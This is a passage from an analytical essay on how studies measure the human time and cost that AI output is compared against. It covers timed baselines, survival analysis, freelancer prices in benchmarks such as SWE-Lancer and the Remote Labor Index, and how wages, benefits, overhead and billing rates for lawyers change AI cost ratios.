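Participants could be paid for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should have been around eight hours, but it was about 1.5. OpenAI's o3 model had a longer horizon in the same study, at around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues rightly reject the conclusion that o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals on these tasks, because so many of the human failures resulted from the pay scheme. But the same decisions to give up also affected the baseline times, which included only successful attempts, so the pay scheme must have distorted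 those times to some extent too.

### The geometric mean and the ordinary mean

After filtering, METR combines the successful times on each task by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5.

Working times tend to have a long tail because someone can run three hours over on a two-hour task but can't finish it three hours early. Kwa and colleagues found that their times were roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. For such data, the geometric mean is a good estimate of the median and is less affected by one very slow participant than the arithmetic mean is. It also better predicted which tasks AI models would complete.

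In its note on the method's limits, METR estimates that using arithmetic means instead would raise its averages by about 25%. METR considers its choices reasonable but says they involved judgement and that consistency mattered most.

The geometric mean is a sensible choice for METR's purpose of ranking tasks by difficulty, but it is wrong for budgeting because it understates the total hours worked. If a company gives the task above to 100 employees, and half take 1 hour and half take 4, it pays for 250 hours of work. Multiplying the geometric mean by 100 gives 200 hours, which is a fifth too low. A cost ratio based on METR's durations would understate the human cost by about the same proportion, before any correction for failures.

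### Five attempts and four durations

In a hypothetical example, five professionals attempt the same task. Three finish, after 1, 2 and 4 hours. The other two give up, after 3 and 8 hours. An AI agent completes the task in 15 minutes.

| Rule | Calculation | Human time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two shortest successes | (1 + 2) ÷ 2 | 1.5 hours | 6 |
| Geometric mean of the successes | cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 | 2 hours | 8 |
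| Arithmetic mean of the successes | (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 | 2.33 hours | 9.3 |
| Constant-rate estimate with failures | 18 ÷ 3 | 6 hours | 24 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, even though nobody misremembered anything. Most of the difference comes from the two people who gave up. They worked for 11 of the 18 hours, and only the last row includes them.

The last row uses a simple form of survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only the minimum time they survived. Similarly, someone who gives up after 8 hours would have needed more than 8 hours to finish. The constant-rate version assumes that everyone has the same chance of finishing in any given hour, however long they have already worked. With three successes in 18 hours of work, the best estimate is one success every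 6 hours, or an average duration of 6 hours.

The assumption of a constant completion rate is implausible for most professional work. The chance of finishing a report is close to zero in the first ten minutes, rises as the work nears completion, and may fall again for people who are stuck. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique that doesn't assume a constant rate, gives a median of 4 hours for the same five attempts. The constant-rate model gives a similar median, about 4.2 hours, but its average is higher because a constant rate implies that a few people will take extremely long. Part of the jump from 2 hours to 6 therefore comes from switching from a typical time to an average.

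Both methods also assume that the people who gave up had the same prospects as those still working at that point. The METR contractors who gave up probably didn't, since many expected the rest of the task to take too long, so even 6 hours could be too low. For someone who lacked the expertise to finish at all, no duration would be correct. METR says survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length but doesn't estimate by how much.

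The 6 hours can also be interpreted without these assumptions. An employer who paid all five people by the hour bought 18 hours of work and got three usable results, at 6 hours each. An AI cost that includes failed runs is calculated the same way, so a study that compares it with the hours of successful people alone makes the AI look worse than it should. But the comparison depends on how realistic the failures are, since in an ordinary firm a manager would eventually notice that someone was stuck and send help.

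### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, avoided most of this by making people revise their work until it passed. Their benchmark, developed at the Chinese company Baidu, has 100 office tasks, such as fixing a document's layout or turning data in an image into a spreadsheet. The human times are meant to represent how long a junior office worker would take without AI. The researchers recruited 20 people through interviews and sample tasks.

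Two randomly chosen people do each task, and a senior expert checks each result. If a result doesn't meet the requirements, the worker has to revise it, and the revision time counts toward the total. When the slower worker takes more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third person does the task too. The task's duration is the mean of the two shortest valid times. Across the benchmark, the average task duration is 2.32 hours and the median is 2.03 hours.

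The revision rule improves on the success filter because it records a long time for a person who struggles instead of dropping them from the data. Averaging the two shortest times undoes some of this improvement. Suppose the first two workers need 2 and 3 hours, a difference large enough to bring in a third worker. The average of the first two is 2.5 hours. If the third takes 4 hours, the result remains 2.5, and if the third takes 1 hour, it falls to 1.5. An additional attempt can lower the duration but never raise it. Zhou and colleagues wanted to limit the influence of unusually slow attempts, which is reasonable if those people were distracted, but employers also pay people who are simply slow.

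Pay rewarded speed here too. Workers earned points on each task, and each day the top quarter of workers by points received 1.5 times their base salary. A submission that failed its first check earned no points, so rushing was risky. HCAST contractors could also lose a bonus by failing a task, but they could move on to an easier one, whereas these workers had to finish the task they had.

The quality check is the weak point, as Zhou and colleagues admit that the expert couldn't verify every detail. When they later scored the best human submission for each task with detailed automatic tests, the average was 27.79 out of 100. On 29% of the tasks, that submission scored zero, for example because it failed a basic test of whether the file was usable. A success filter based on those tests would leave these tasks with no human time. The 2.32 hours are the time needed to produce work that a supervisor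 accepts, which is often the standard in an office, not the time needed to do the task well.

The human baseline also takes its score from the best submission but its time from the two fastest, and the best submission could easily be the slowest. Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the AI models compared, averaged 17.51 points and 0.193 hours per task. That is about 12 times as fast as the human baseline, but the people who reached 27.79 points may have taken longer than the baseline time.

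### Recorded times for GDPval's tasks

Timing experts on GDPval's tasks would make its self-reported durations easier to judge, and Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this in *Joules-to-GDP*. They study how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, so they need a human time for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks. They use what they call recorded completion times of experts who worked without AI. Each record covers setting up, reading the request and the source files, doing the work and checking it. A second group of experts used AI and took less time.

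The median time without AI is 2.34 hours, while Patwardhan and colleagues give a self-reported median of 5 hours for the same 220 tasks. If both figures are accurate, GDPval's times are far too high as estimates of how long its tasks take in their published form.

The annotations came from Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development. Zeinali and colleagues don't report how many experts were timed, how experienced they were, or how their time was measured. The records for experts who used AI contain full transcripts and separate working and waiting times for each step, which strongly suggests automatic logging. The records for experts who worked without AI contain only a breakdown of their time into four activities, which software could have recorded or the experts could have filled in afterwards.

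Zeinali and colleagues are also inconsistent about how they describe the times. The times are "recorded" in the main text, but in the appendix that gives the 2.34 hours they are "time estimates" that "characterize expected expert effort". They also describe the human deliverables as GDPval's own, which GDPval's task writers had already produced, so Snorkel's experts may have estimated times for finished files instead of redoing the tasks. Until Zeinali and colleagues clarify this, the 2.34 hours can only be treated as a second estimate of how long GDPval's tasks take, though they may be a measurement.

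Speed and cost ratios depend on averages rather than medians, but the paper doesn't give an average for all 220 tasks. It gives average expert times for 13 groups of occupations, but only for the tasks on which GLM 5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat or tied the expert. Some of these averages cover only two or three tasks, including the 9.04 hours for production work (two tasks) and the 1.31 hours for legal work (three).

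Combining the groups using the paper's economic weights gives an average of about 3.2 hours for the tasks that GLM 5.2 won or tied, which make up 58% of the weighted total. For the recorded times to average 404 minutes, as in GDPval's speed analysis, the experts would have needed nearly 12 hours on the tasks that the model lost. That is possible, since models tend to do worse on longer tasks, but the gap would be very large. This calculation is rough because it uses economic weights, while GDPval's average counts every task equally.

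Another rough estimate assumes that the recorded times are as unevenly distributed as the self-reports, whose mean for these tasks is 1.9 times the median (9.49 hours against 5). The mean recorded time would then be about 4.4 hours. Both estimates suggest that the recorded mean is well below the self-reported one, but the actual figure is missing. Zeinali and colleagues plan to release the times for individual tasks, and anyone could then calculate it.

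The published averages by occupation shouldn't serve as human baselines in the meantime. They depend on which tasks one model won, according to an AI judge that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. A stronger model would win more tasks, probably including some longer ones, and the apparent human time would rise even though people had worked no slower.

### How many people to time

Following published guidance on human baselines would have prevented some of this uncertainty. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and wrote recommendations and a reporting checklist. They advise researchers to define the population their participants represent, recruit from it suitably and check the quality of the participants' work. They recommend giving people and AI comparable instructions and conditions, and scoring both the same way. They also ask for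 measures of uncertainty and enough detail about participants and procedure for others to judge or repeat the study.

Wei and colleagues recommend running a power analysis before the study to calculate how many participants it needs to detect a difference of a given size. The number depends on how much people vary and how precise the answer has to be.

If the times on a task are log-normal, METR's 25% gap between the two kinds of mean implies that about two-thirds of successful people finish within a factor of two of the typical time. With four successes, roughly METR's average, the 95% margin of error on a single task is then a factor of 1.9 in either direction, so a measured duration of 2 hours could mean anything from about 1 hour to almost 4. Ten successes narrow the margin to a factor of 1.5, and it takes about 35 to get within 25%. The real spread is probably somewhat wider, because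 a handful of attempts will often miss the slowest people.

Few studies can afford 35 experts per task, and most don't need them. Random errors on individual tasks largely cancel in an average over many tasks. With 76 tasks and four successful attempts at each, the margin of error for the overall level shrinks to about 8%, provided that the attempts are independent. METR likewise found that adding random noise to its task times barely affected its results. A claim that AI is 20 times as fast at one task requires many more experts per task than a claim about a whole benchmark.

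Adding participants doesn't correct a bias that affects every task in the same direction. If half of the people give up on the long tasks and the study drops their attempts, timing ten times as many people under the same rules only produces a more precise estimate that is still too short. A study with a limited budget may therefore gain more from paying people to finish than from recruiting more people.

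## Contractor quotes and prices paid for finished work

A study can also measure human cost by the price of the finished work instead of the worker's hours. If a company would otherwise pay a designer $200 for a logo, the human cost is $200, however long the designer takes. This method suits work that firms buy from outside, and it avoids multiplying an uncertain number of hours by a wage that may not be that of the person doing the work. But a price covers much more than working time, and researchers often record something other than what a client paid.

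### Budgets, quotes, payments and estimates

A single job can have several prices. Comunica, an open-source software project, sets out its rules for paid work in its *Bounty Procedures*. A company may start by naming a budget, and interested developers reply with quotes, each giving a cost and a time frame. The company and the association behind the project then negotiate a fixed payment, allowing for a 15% overhead. If the overhead is added on top, the company pays $1,150 for work that earns the developer $1,000, so a study also has to specify whether its figure is what the client paid or what the worker received.

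An advertised budget is the weakest of these figures because nobody has agreed to work for it. A client posting on Upwork's forum as JOHN C (2018) offered a fixed $10 for a job and received several bids of $10. When the client tried to hire one of the bidders, the freelancer asked for $100 and explained that the bid had defaulted to the client's figure. This is only one anecdote, but both the budget and the bid were a tenth of what the freelancer actually wanted.

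Other studies estimate the market value of tasks afterwards, without any transaction. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) tests AI models on more than 1,100 programming tasks with an average estimated price of about $306. The paper puts their total value at about $1.6 million, but that number of tasks at that average price would total only about $340,000. A price that a client agreed to and paid is better evidence of cost than an estimate.

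### What freelancers reported for the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gathered 240 complete freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and browser games. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. For most projects, the professional who had done the work also reported how long it took and what it cost:

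| | Mean | Median | Highest | Projects with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $632.60 | $200 | $22,500 | 95% |
| Time | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours | 450 hours | 84% |

The cost of each project is either what the freelancer earned or what they considered a fair price for recreating the work from scratch. Clients had paid for most of the projects, but the averages combine payments with estimates and depend heavily on a few large jobs. The $22,500 project alone adds about $100 to the mean.

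Mazeika and colleagues compared the reported project times with Upwork's records of 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen freelancers, and the averages were similar. This supports the 29-hour average, which Brand and Burnham thought might be biased, but it can't show whether the reported time for any particular project is right.

The prices look less typical of Upwork than the project times do. The freelancers the researchers recruited had averaged 2,341 hours, 89 jobs and $23,364 in earnings on Upwork. That comes to about 26 hours and $263 per job, or $10 an hour. The benchmark's projects took about as long but cost 2.4 times as much, or about $22 an hour. Freelancers may have offered the researchers their most impressive work, and some projects came from professionals outside Upwork who may charge more. A cost ratio based on the benchmark's prices may therefore be too high for an ordinary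 Upwork job.

The AI agents' attempts cost $2.34 on average, so the naive ratio of human to AI cost is about 270. But Manus, the best of the agents tested in 2025, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if clients use AI where it succeeds and pay the human price everywhere else. With Manus alone, autoflation would be at most 1.2%, and this leaves out the cost of failed attempts. At $2.34 per attempt, trying the agent on every priced project would cost more than $500, nearly a third of the $1,720.

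### What a contractor charges for besides the work

In the invented example of the market report, a contractor asked $600 for work that took a similar analyst 5 hours in a timed session, or $250 at $50 an hour. The rest of the quote might break down like this:

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Writing the report (5 hours) | $250 |
| Settling with the client what it should cover (1 hour) | $50 |
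| One round of revisions (1.5 hours) | $75 |
| Unpaid bids for other jobs (2 hours) | $100 |
| Platform fee (10%) | $60 |
| Allowance for risk, and profit | $65 |

A timed session normally captures only the first row. But someone also has to tell an AI agent what the report should cover and ask it for revisions. The contractor's $600 includes that effort, while the agent's $5 does not.

The allowance for risk can be large because contractors often agree to a price before they know how much work a job involves. In *The California Guys*, Pike recalls promising a client that a website would support "popular, modern browsers". The client took this to include several browsers that Pike hadn't planned for, and also kept asking for design changes. Pike worked five times the estimated hours. On a fixed price, that would cut hourly pay to a fifth of what the contractor expected, and a contractor who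 has had a job like this will probably quote more for the next one.

A contractor's price may also cover work that the AI doesn't have to do. For some Remote Labor Index projects, the freelancer's work included features that Mazeika and colleagues left out of the agents' brief, and the reported price presumably still covers those features.

### Real payments in SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer (2025), by Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI, used software jobs that Expensify, a maker of expense-tracking software, had paid freelancers to do through Upwork. According to Expensify, the benchmark has 1,488 tasks, with payouts of up to $32,000 for complex features. The payouts total $1 million, an average of about $670 per task. A model's score is the sum of the payouts for the tasks it completes, and the best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored $403,000.

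These amounts are much more certain than an expert's guess, but they come from an unusual working arrangement. In *Getting Started*, Expensify tells developers to reproduce a bug, find its cause and write a detailed proposal before anyone hires them. Expensify employees or trusted contributors then choose a proposal, and only its author gets the job. Payment comes at least seven days after the finished code reaches users.

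Developers whose proposals lose may get nothing for the time they spent. Suppose five developers each spend 3 hours investigating a bug, and the winner spends another 5 hours fixing it for $1,000. The winner earns $125 an hour for 8 hours of work, but the five together worked 20 hours, which comes to $50 an hour. A developer who wins one such job in five also averages $50 an hour, so dividing the price by the winner's hours alone overstates what the work pays.

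The final payment can also depend on what happens after the developer is hired. Expensify's contributor rules halve the payment if the new code breaks something else. An earlier version added a 50% bonus for code accepted within three business days and deducted 50% if acceptance came between the sixth and ninth. A $1,000 job could therefore pay a faster developer $1,500 and a slower one $500. Anyone inferring working time from those payments could easily conclude that the faster job took three times as long.

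Expensify's announcement of the benchmark doesn't explain how the company set the price of each job or whether it raised the price when a job stayed unsolved. If Expensify raised prices this way, the final payment would still be a sound measure of what the client had to spend, but a worse measure of effort, since a bug doesn't take four times as many hours to fix when the client raises the price from $1,000 to $4,000.

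### Fees paid to people in a study

Researchers sometimes use what they paid their own participants as the human cost. Wang and colleagues did this, and their average was $24.79 per task. They hired three freelancers for each task, using portfolios and client ratings to choose people with relevant education and current professional experience. The freelancers could use any software, including AI, and a program recorded their mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots.

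This fee is a real payment, but for taking part in a study. A freelancer might ask for more because of the recording, or accept less because the job is short and clearly specified. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so the $24.79 partly reflects the price of AI-assisted work.

The agent costs are for OpenHands, an open-source agent, which cost $0.94 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The study's time saving of 88.3% also covers two commercial agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, so its speed and cost ratios describe different groups of agents.

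The average costs include failed work, and paying someone to redo it could change the cost ratio substantially. Suppose the $2.39 agent gets half of the tasks right and a freelancer does the rest from scratch. The average cost is then $2.39 plus half of $24.79, or $14.79. The cost ratio falls from about 10 to 1.7, excluding the cost of checking which tasks failed.

A study's own payments can be a misleading measure of human cost. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of existing work, but they were buying copies of projects that clients had often already paid for. Using $41 as the human cost would understate the $632.60 that the creators reported by a factor of about 15.

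### Office work at three dollars an hour

Zhou and colleagues give each of the 100 office tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal a "task price proxy" as well as a measured time. The proxy has a mean of $6.86 and a median of $5.11. For about 20% of the tasks, it comes from office workers who had previously outsourced similar tasks online. Three experts independently estimated the rest, considering the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay.

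The researchers usually average the three estimates, but they drop the highest or lowest if it is at least twice as far from the middle estimate as the one at the other end. Estimates of $4, $5 and $6.99 give a result of $5.33. If the third estimate is $7 instead, they drop it and the result falls to $4.50. The rule also drops many estimates that differ only through ordinary disagreement. If the middle estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two, the researchers will drop an estimate about two-thirds of the time.

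Zhou and colleagues use this proxy as the human cost in their comparison with AI, although they paid the people who did the tasks a daily salary. The proxy equals about $3 an hour for the average task, which took 2.32 hours. The Qwen3.7-Plus model cost about $0.22 per task, so the human cost was roughly 32 times as high. At the $22 an hour implied by the Remote Labor Index, the same time would cost $51 and the ratio would be about 240.

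The figure is low partly because of where the prices come from. The study gives them in Chinese yuan and converts them at the market exchange rate. Zhou and colleagues describe the proxy both as an estimate of the market price and as a sign of what users are willing to pay. If a manager would pay only $5 to have a document reformatted, but no competent person would spend two hours on it for less than $20, the proxy might give a price at which nobody would do the job.

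### Whether prices track effort

Even within one project, the same price can buy different amounts of work depending on where the freelancer lives. Expensify invites freelancers from all over the world, and $1,000 buys 20 hours from a developer who charges $50 an hour but 50 hours from one who charges $20. Prices also depend on the number of bidders. A client who urgently needs a rare skill may have to accept the only quote, while hundreds of people may compete to design a logo.

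Newcomers sometimes charge little to build a reputation. Eye on Design's *Being a Freelance Designer Has Never Been Easy and Never Been Harder* describes a designer whose first job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid about $40. Her rates rose as she collected good reviews. She may also have become faster and better, but part of the increase probably came from the reviews, which reassure clients without changing how long a design takes.

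Some clients also set prices in tiers too coarse to reflect the hours worked. Until July 2020, Open Collective, a platform for funding community projects, paid outside developers $100 for coding jobs of "minimal or unknown complexity", $200 for simple ones and $500 for medium ones. A ten-minute fix and a job that turned out to take two days could both have paid $100.

Price and time are still clearly related in the Remote Labor Index. Their correlation is 0.785 on logarithmic scales, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in the logarithm of price. The true link may be weaker, because the same person usually reported both figures and could have calculated one from the other.

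SWE-Lancer also casts doubt on using payments to estimate hours. METR's note on the limits of time horizons says that a task's monetary value should be a decent proxy for engineer-hours, yet OpenAI found no correlation between that value and a model's success rate. METR's research relies on AI models succeeding less often on tasks that take people longer, so if payments tracked hours well, models should also have done worse on the expensive tasks. The note's author didn't know why they hadn't.

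Noisy prices alone are not a good explanation, since as much noise as in the Remote Labor Index would weaken the relationship without removing it. The range of prices may have been too narrow to show a clear relationship. The average was $670, so at most half of the tasks can have paid more than about $1,350, although an occasional feature paid $32,000. The payments also may not have matched what the models had to do. In some tasks, a model only chooses the best of several developers' proposals, and Expensify reports that models did better at this than at writing code. If the price of such a task is the payment for the whole fix, it is a poor measure of the effort of choosing.

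The payments may also have tracked human hours, with task length mattering less to the models on this codebase. OpenAI compared prices with AI success but included no human times, so its finding can't distinguish this possibility from a poor link between price and effort. Timing several developers on a sample of cheap and expensive SWE-Lancer tasks would help settle this. Without such a check, researchers can use the payments as evidence of what Expensify spent, but shouldn't divide them by an hourly rate and treat the result as human working time.

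## Turning hours into money on the same basis as AI costs

To turn an expert's time into a cost, a study needs an hourly price. In recent official US figures, an hour of a lawyer's time is about $77 in wages, $154 in full cost to the employer, or $835 in fees to the client. Each price is reasonable for some purposes, but a cost ratio is misleading when the human price and the AI price cover different things.

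### What the government's wage survey measures

GDPval and *Joules-to-GDP* take their wages from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the US government's survey of wages by occupation. The latest results, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), cover about 830 occupations as of May 2025. The Bureau samples 1.1 million workplaces in six rounds over three years and adjusts the older wages to the latest date. About two-thirds of the workplaces respond, and the Bureau estimates figures for the rest from similar workplaces that responded.

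An OEWS wage is gross pay for normal hours. It includes commissions, tips and production bonuses, but not overtime, other bonuses or the employer's spending on benefits. It can therefore understate pay in some of the professions in AI benchmarks. GDPval's experts, for example, had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs and the law firm White & Case, where a year-end bonus can be a large part of someone's pay.

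The survey also leaves out the self-employed and the partners of unincorporated firms. For lawyers, this excludes many of the best paid, but also lawyers who practise alone and may earn less than the median employee, so including these groups could raise or lower the median.

### From a task to a wage

Matching a task to a wage is simple in both studies because each GDPval task belongs to one occupation and gets that occupation's median wage. The national median for lawyers was $76.76 an hour in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Lawyer Salary*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures.

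A single median wage covers people who earn very different amounts. O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages* shows that in May 2024 the median wage for lawyers was $72.67 an hour, but a tenth of lawyers earned $34.99 or less and a tenth earned at least $115. The table gives the upper figure only as "$115.00+", so it can't be used to price a top lawyer's hour.

Some occupations don't have their own wage figure. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in an appendix that penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, fall into a catch-all category called "Computer Occupations, All Other". The median wage for that category is a weak guide to what penetration testers earn, and studies of their work have used salaries from a job site instead.

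Pricing a whole task at one occupation's rate can also overstate its cost. A law firm might give the document sorting in a five-hour task to a paralegal, but the benchmark prices all five hours at a lawyer's rate.

The median wage probably understates what GDPval's experts cost, because OpenAI chose them selectively. It accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and looked for a history of promotion and management responsibility. If the lawyers it chose earned as much as the top tenth of their profession, their hours would cost at least 58% more than at the median wage. The experts' 14 years of experience may be a weaker reason to expect higher pay, since 14 years is mid-career and the median worker may be at that stage too.

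Zeinali and colleagues tested a smaller change, replacing each occupation's median wage with its mean. They credit the GLM 5.2 model with the expert time behind every task it won or tied, and the value of that time rose 15%, from $74.19 to $85.57 per task. The AI's cost stayed at $1.92, so the ratio of value to cost rose from about 39 to 45. Lawyers are typical, with a mean salary of $185,840, or $89.35 an hour, which is 16% above their median.

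The mean hourly wage is better for estimating savings across a whole profession, because multiplying it by the number of hours gives the total wage bill. The median better describes what a typical worker earns. Both understate the cost of experts who are paid more than their profession as a whole.

### The price of a lawyer's hour

An hour of work costs an employer more than the wage. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), full-time workers in private industry earned an average of $36.97 per hour worked in June 2026, and their benefits cost another $17.03. The benefits include $4.40 for paid leave, which should be counted in the cost of an hour worked because employers also pay salaries while employees are on holiday.

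Benefits therefore add 46% to the average wage. For the median lawyer, that is about $35 an hour, which brings the total to $112. The 46% is an average over all full-time jobs, but it is probably close to the figure for professionals. In *Attachment F. Industry Wage Rates (2022$)*, part of a US government filing, benefits in manufacturing add 45% for managers, 51% for professionals and 45% for clerical staff.

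The next cost to add is overhead, such as office space, utilities, supplies and the time that managers and personnel departments spend on each employee. The US health department must account for all this when it estimates what a new regulation will cost businesses. Its default, given in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), is to double the wage when there are no better data for the industry. Kearsley's example is a lawyer, whose wage of $74.58 becomes $149.16. Doubling the newer median gives $153.52.

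The doubling is a convention rather than a measurement. ThinkAdvisor's *Obama HHS Explains How to Estimate Health Regulation Pain* (2017) quotes earlier guidance in which the department warned that overhead costs "vary greatly across industries and firm sizes" and that no national data on them were readily available. The manufacturing filing adds only 20% to wages and benefits, which would put the lawyer's hour at about $135. The loaded labour cost of the same lawyer can therefore range from $112 to $154 an hour, so a study that uses such a figure should list what it includes.

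A client who hires a law firm pays yet another price. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *The Fitzpatrick Matrix* lists hourly rates for complex federal lawsuits in Washington, for use when the losing side has to pay the winner's legal fees. The 2026 rate for a lawyer with 14 years of experience, the same as GDPval's average expert, is $835 an hour.

| Price of one lawyer hour | Amount | Multiple of the wage |
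|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $76.76 | 1.0 |
| Wage and benefits | $112 | 1.5 |
| With overhead at 20% of wage and benefits | $135 | 1.8 |
| With the health department's default | $154 | 2.0 |
| Court-appointed lawyer | $177 | 2.3 |
| Washington litigator, 14 years of experience | $835 | 10.9 |

The jump to $835 reflects an expensive city and a demanding kind of case as well as a markup, which alone would not explain so large a difference. Experience explains little of it, because the matrix sets a rate of $578 even for lawyers in the year they graduate. The figures come from rates that lawyers asked courts to award, and when statistical models gave different results, the office chose the one with higher rates to avoid disputes over fees.

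The $177 is the hourly rate federal courts pay appointed lawyers in cases without a possible death sentence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Attorney Hourly Rates* (2026). A lawyer in private practice has to cover office costs and benefits out of that. The rate is only 15% above the doubled wage, which suggests the health department's rule is reasonable for lawyers. But the government sets this rate, and many clients would have to pay more to hire a lawyer.

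A study shouldn't switch between these prices just because one is easier to find. The median wage covers employees across the country, while $835 an hour is the rate for an experienced litigator in one city. A task writer's 14 years of experience don't justify pricing a benchmark task at $835 an hour if a junior lawyer in a small town could do it.

### What has to match

Studies usually measure AI costs by the API price, which is what a developer charges outside customers for running its model. GDPval uses the average amount invoiced per task. This price may include a profit on top of the cost of hardware and electricity, or it may be below cost if the developer is trying to win customers, and the invoice doesn't show which.

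Whether the developer's profit margin matters depends on the question. For a company deciding whether to use AI, the price it pays is the cost, whatever the developer earns from it. In a comparison of the resources used by AI and human work, a subsidised price would understate the resources AI uses, and a price that includes a large profit would overstate them.

GDPval's naive cost ratio compares this full price for computing with the wage alone, which is only part of what an employer pays, so it understates AI's cost advantage. Doubling the wage would double the naive ratio. The wage nearly cancels out, however, when someone on the same pay has to review the AI's work, because it is then part of both costs.

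Three questions give pairs of prices that belong together:

| Question | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| What does one more task cost? | Extra pay, or the value of the work the employee puts aside | The invoice for the run, or the extra server time |
| What does this work cost the organisation in full? | Wages, benefits, overhead and idle time | Computing, software, support staff and unused capacity |
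| What would an outside supplier charge? | The fee for the finished work | A supplier's price for work produced with AI |

The first pair is the hardest to apply to people. A firm's rent doesn't rise when a lawyer writes one more memo, so counting only extra spending would leave out overhead. Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt (2017), in *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Regulatory Impact Analyses*, argue for including it because the office and the administrators would otherwise have supported other productive work, and losing that support is a cost. Their argument is sound only if the lawyer puts other work aside to write the memo.

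When a comparison includes overhead on both sides, the AI side needs the most care, because computing is so cheap that even a small added cost changes the ratio substantially. GPT-5's naive cost ratio of 474 implies an average cost of about 76 cents per GDPval task. If software licences and technical support added $5 per task, the ratio against the $361 wage cost would fall to 63. Doubling the wage to cover benefits and the employer's overhead would raise it only to 125. A study that adds overhead to the human cost but not to the AI cost may therefore make the comparison less fair.

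In the third pair, an API price covers only one of the costs of supplying finished work. A company that sells AI-drafted contracts also has to pay for software, sales, insurance and probably some human checking, and it passes those costs on to its customers. Comparing a law firm's fee with an API invoice therefore compares the price of finished work with the cost of one input.

### Nine ratios from the same legal tasks

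Published results show how much a cost ratio depends on the prices chosen. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 once on each of GDPval's five public tasks for lawyers, and it won or tied on three. The dollar value they report and the wage they used imply that the successful results replaced about 47 minutes of a lawyer's time per attempt, averaged over all five attempts.

Because the model's weights are public, Zeinali and colleagues ran it on rented servers instead of using an API price. They charged each task for its share of the rent, which covers the hardware and electricity. Amazon charged $63.30 an hour for a server with eight of the necessary chips. The researchers also calculated what the same work would have cost at CoreWeave's hourly rate of $50.44 and Google's of $84.81.

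Combining their AI costs with current prices for a lawyer's hour gives nine different cost ratios:

| Price of the lawyer's hour | CoreWeave ($1.26 per task) | Amazon ($1.58 per task) | Google ($2.11 per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, $76.76 | 48 | 38 | 28 |
| Wage doubled, $153.52 | 96 | 76 | 57 |
| Billed rate, $835 | 521 | 415 | 310 |

Every cell uses the same lawyers' hours and AI runs, so the difference in prices alone makes the largest ratio 18 times the smallest. Five tasks are far too few to estimate how much cheaper AI is at legal work, but adding more tasks would not change the effect of the prices.

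The middle row is the closest match for a company that employs its own lawyers and rents its own servers. Even in this row, Zeinali and colleagues exclude what the company would spend on setting up the system and checking its output. The top row compares the full rent for a server with a figure for the lawyer that apparently leaves out overheads such as office space. The bottom row compares what a client pays with what a supplier spends on computing, and would suit only a client who can run the model without any help.

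The choice of server company also matters more than the choice between mean and median wages. Google charges 68% more than CoreWeave for servers with the same type of chip, while using mean rather than median wages raises the value of the work by 15%.

### Paid hours that nobody saves

Multiplying saved hours by any of these prices assumes that the freed hours are worth something. In their standard method, Baxter and colleagues explicitly assume that an employee who spends less time on one task does other paid work in the same occupation instead. They value that time at the employer's cost because an employer wouldn't normally pay more for an hour than the hour produces.

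Valuing every saved hour at the full hourly rate is a reasonable default for a large organisation with plenty of work waiting. It works less well for a salaried lawyer whose AI tool saves ten or fifteen minutes at a time. The firm's payroll doesn't change, and the lawyer may go home earlier, which benefits the lawyer but doesn't save the firm money. If AI frees 5 hours a week and the lawyer spends 3 of them on other useful work, the saving at $153.52 an hour is $461 rather than $768.

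A law firm that bills by the hour may even lose money when AI saves time on a client's case. Unless the firm fills that time with other work or charges a fixed fee, each hour saved at a rate of $835 saves the client $835 and cuts the firm's revenue by the same amount. A study that reports "money saved" should therefore specify who saves it.

Hourly rates calculated from salaries also leave out unpaid overtime. Dividing a lawyer's annual pay by 2,080 assumes 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, but the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some lawyers work more than that. A lawyer who earns the median salary of $159,670 and works 50 hours a week earns $61 an hour, not $77, so a 5-hour task costs the employer about a fifth less than it would at the $77 rate. An extra task done on a Saturday may add nothing to the employer's costs, unless the added work eventually leads the lawyer to resign.

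Idle hours have the opposite effect. Suppose a firm pays a lawyer for 2,080 hours a year, but only 1,600 go to clients' work and the rest go to training, meetings and waiting for the next case. If the firm's full cost is $153.52 per paid hour, each hour of client work costs it about $200. This is one reason a firm has to charge well above the lawyer's wage just to cover its costs.

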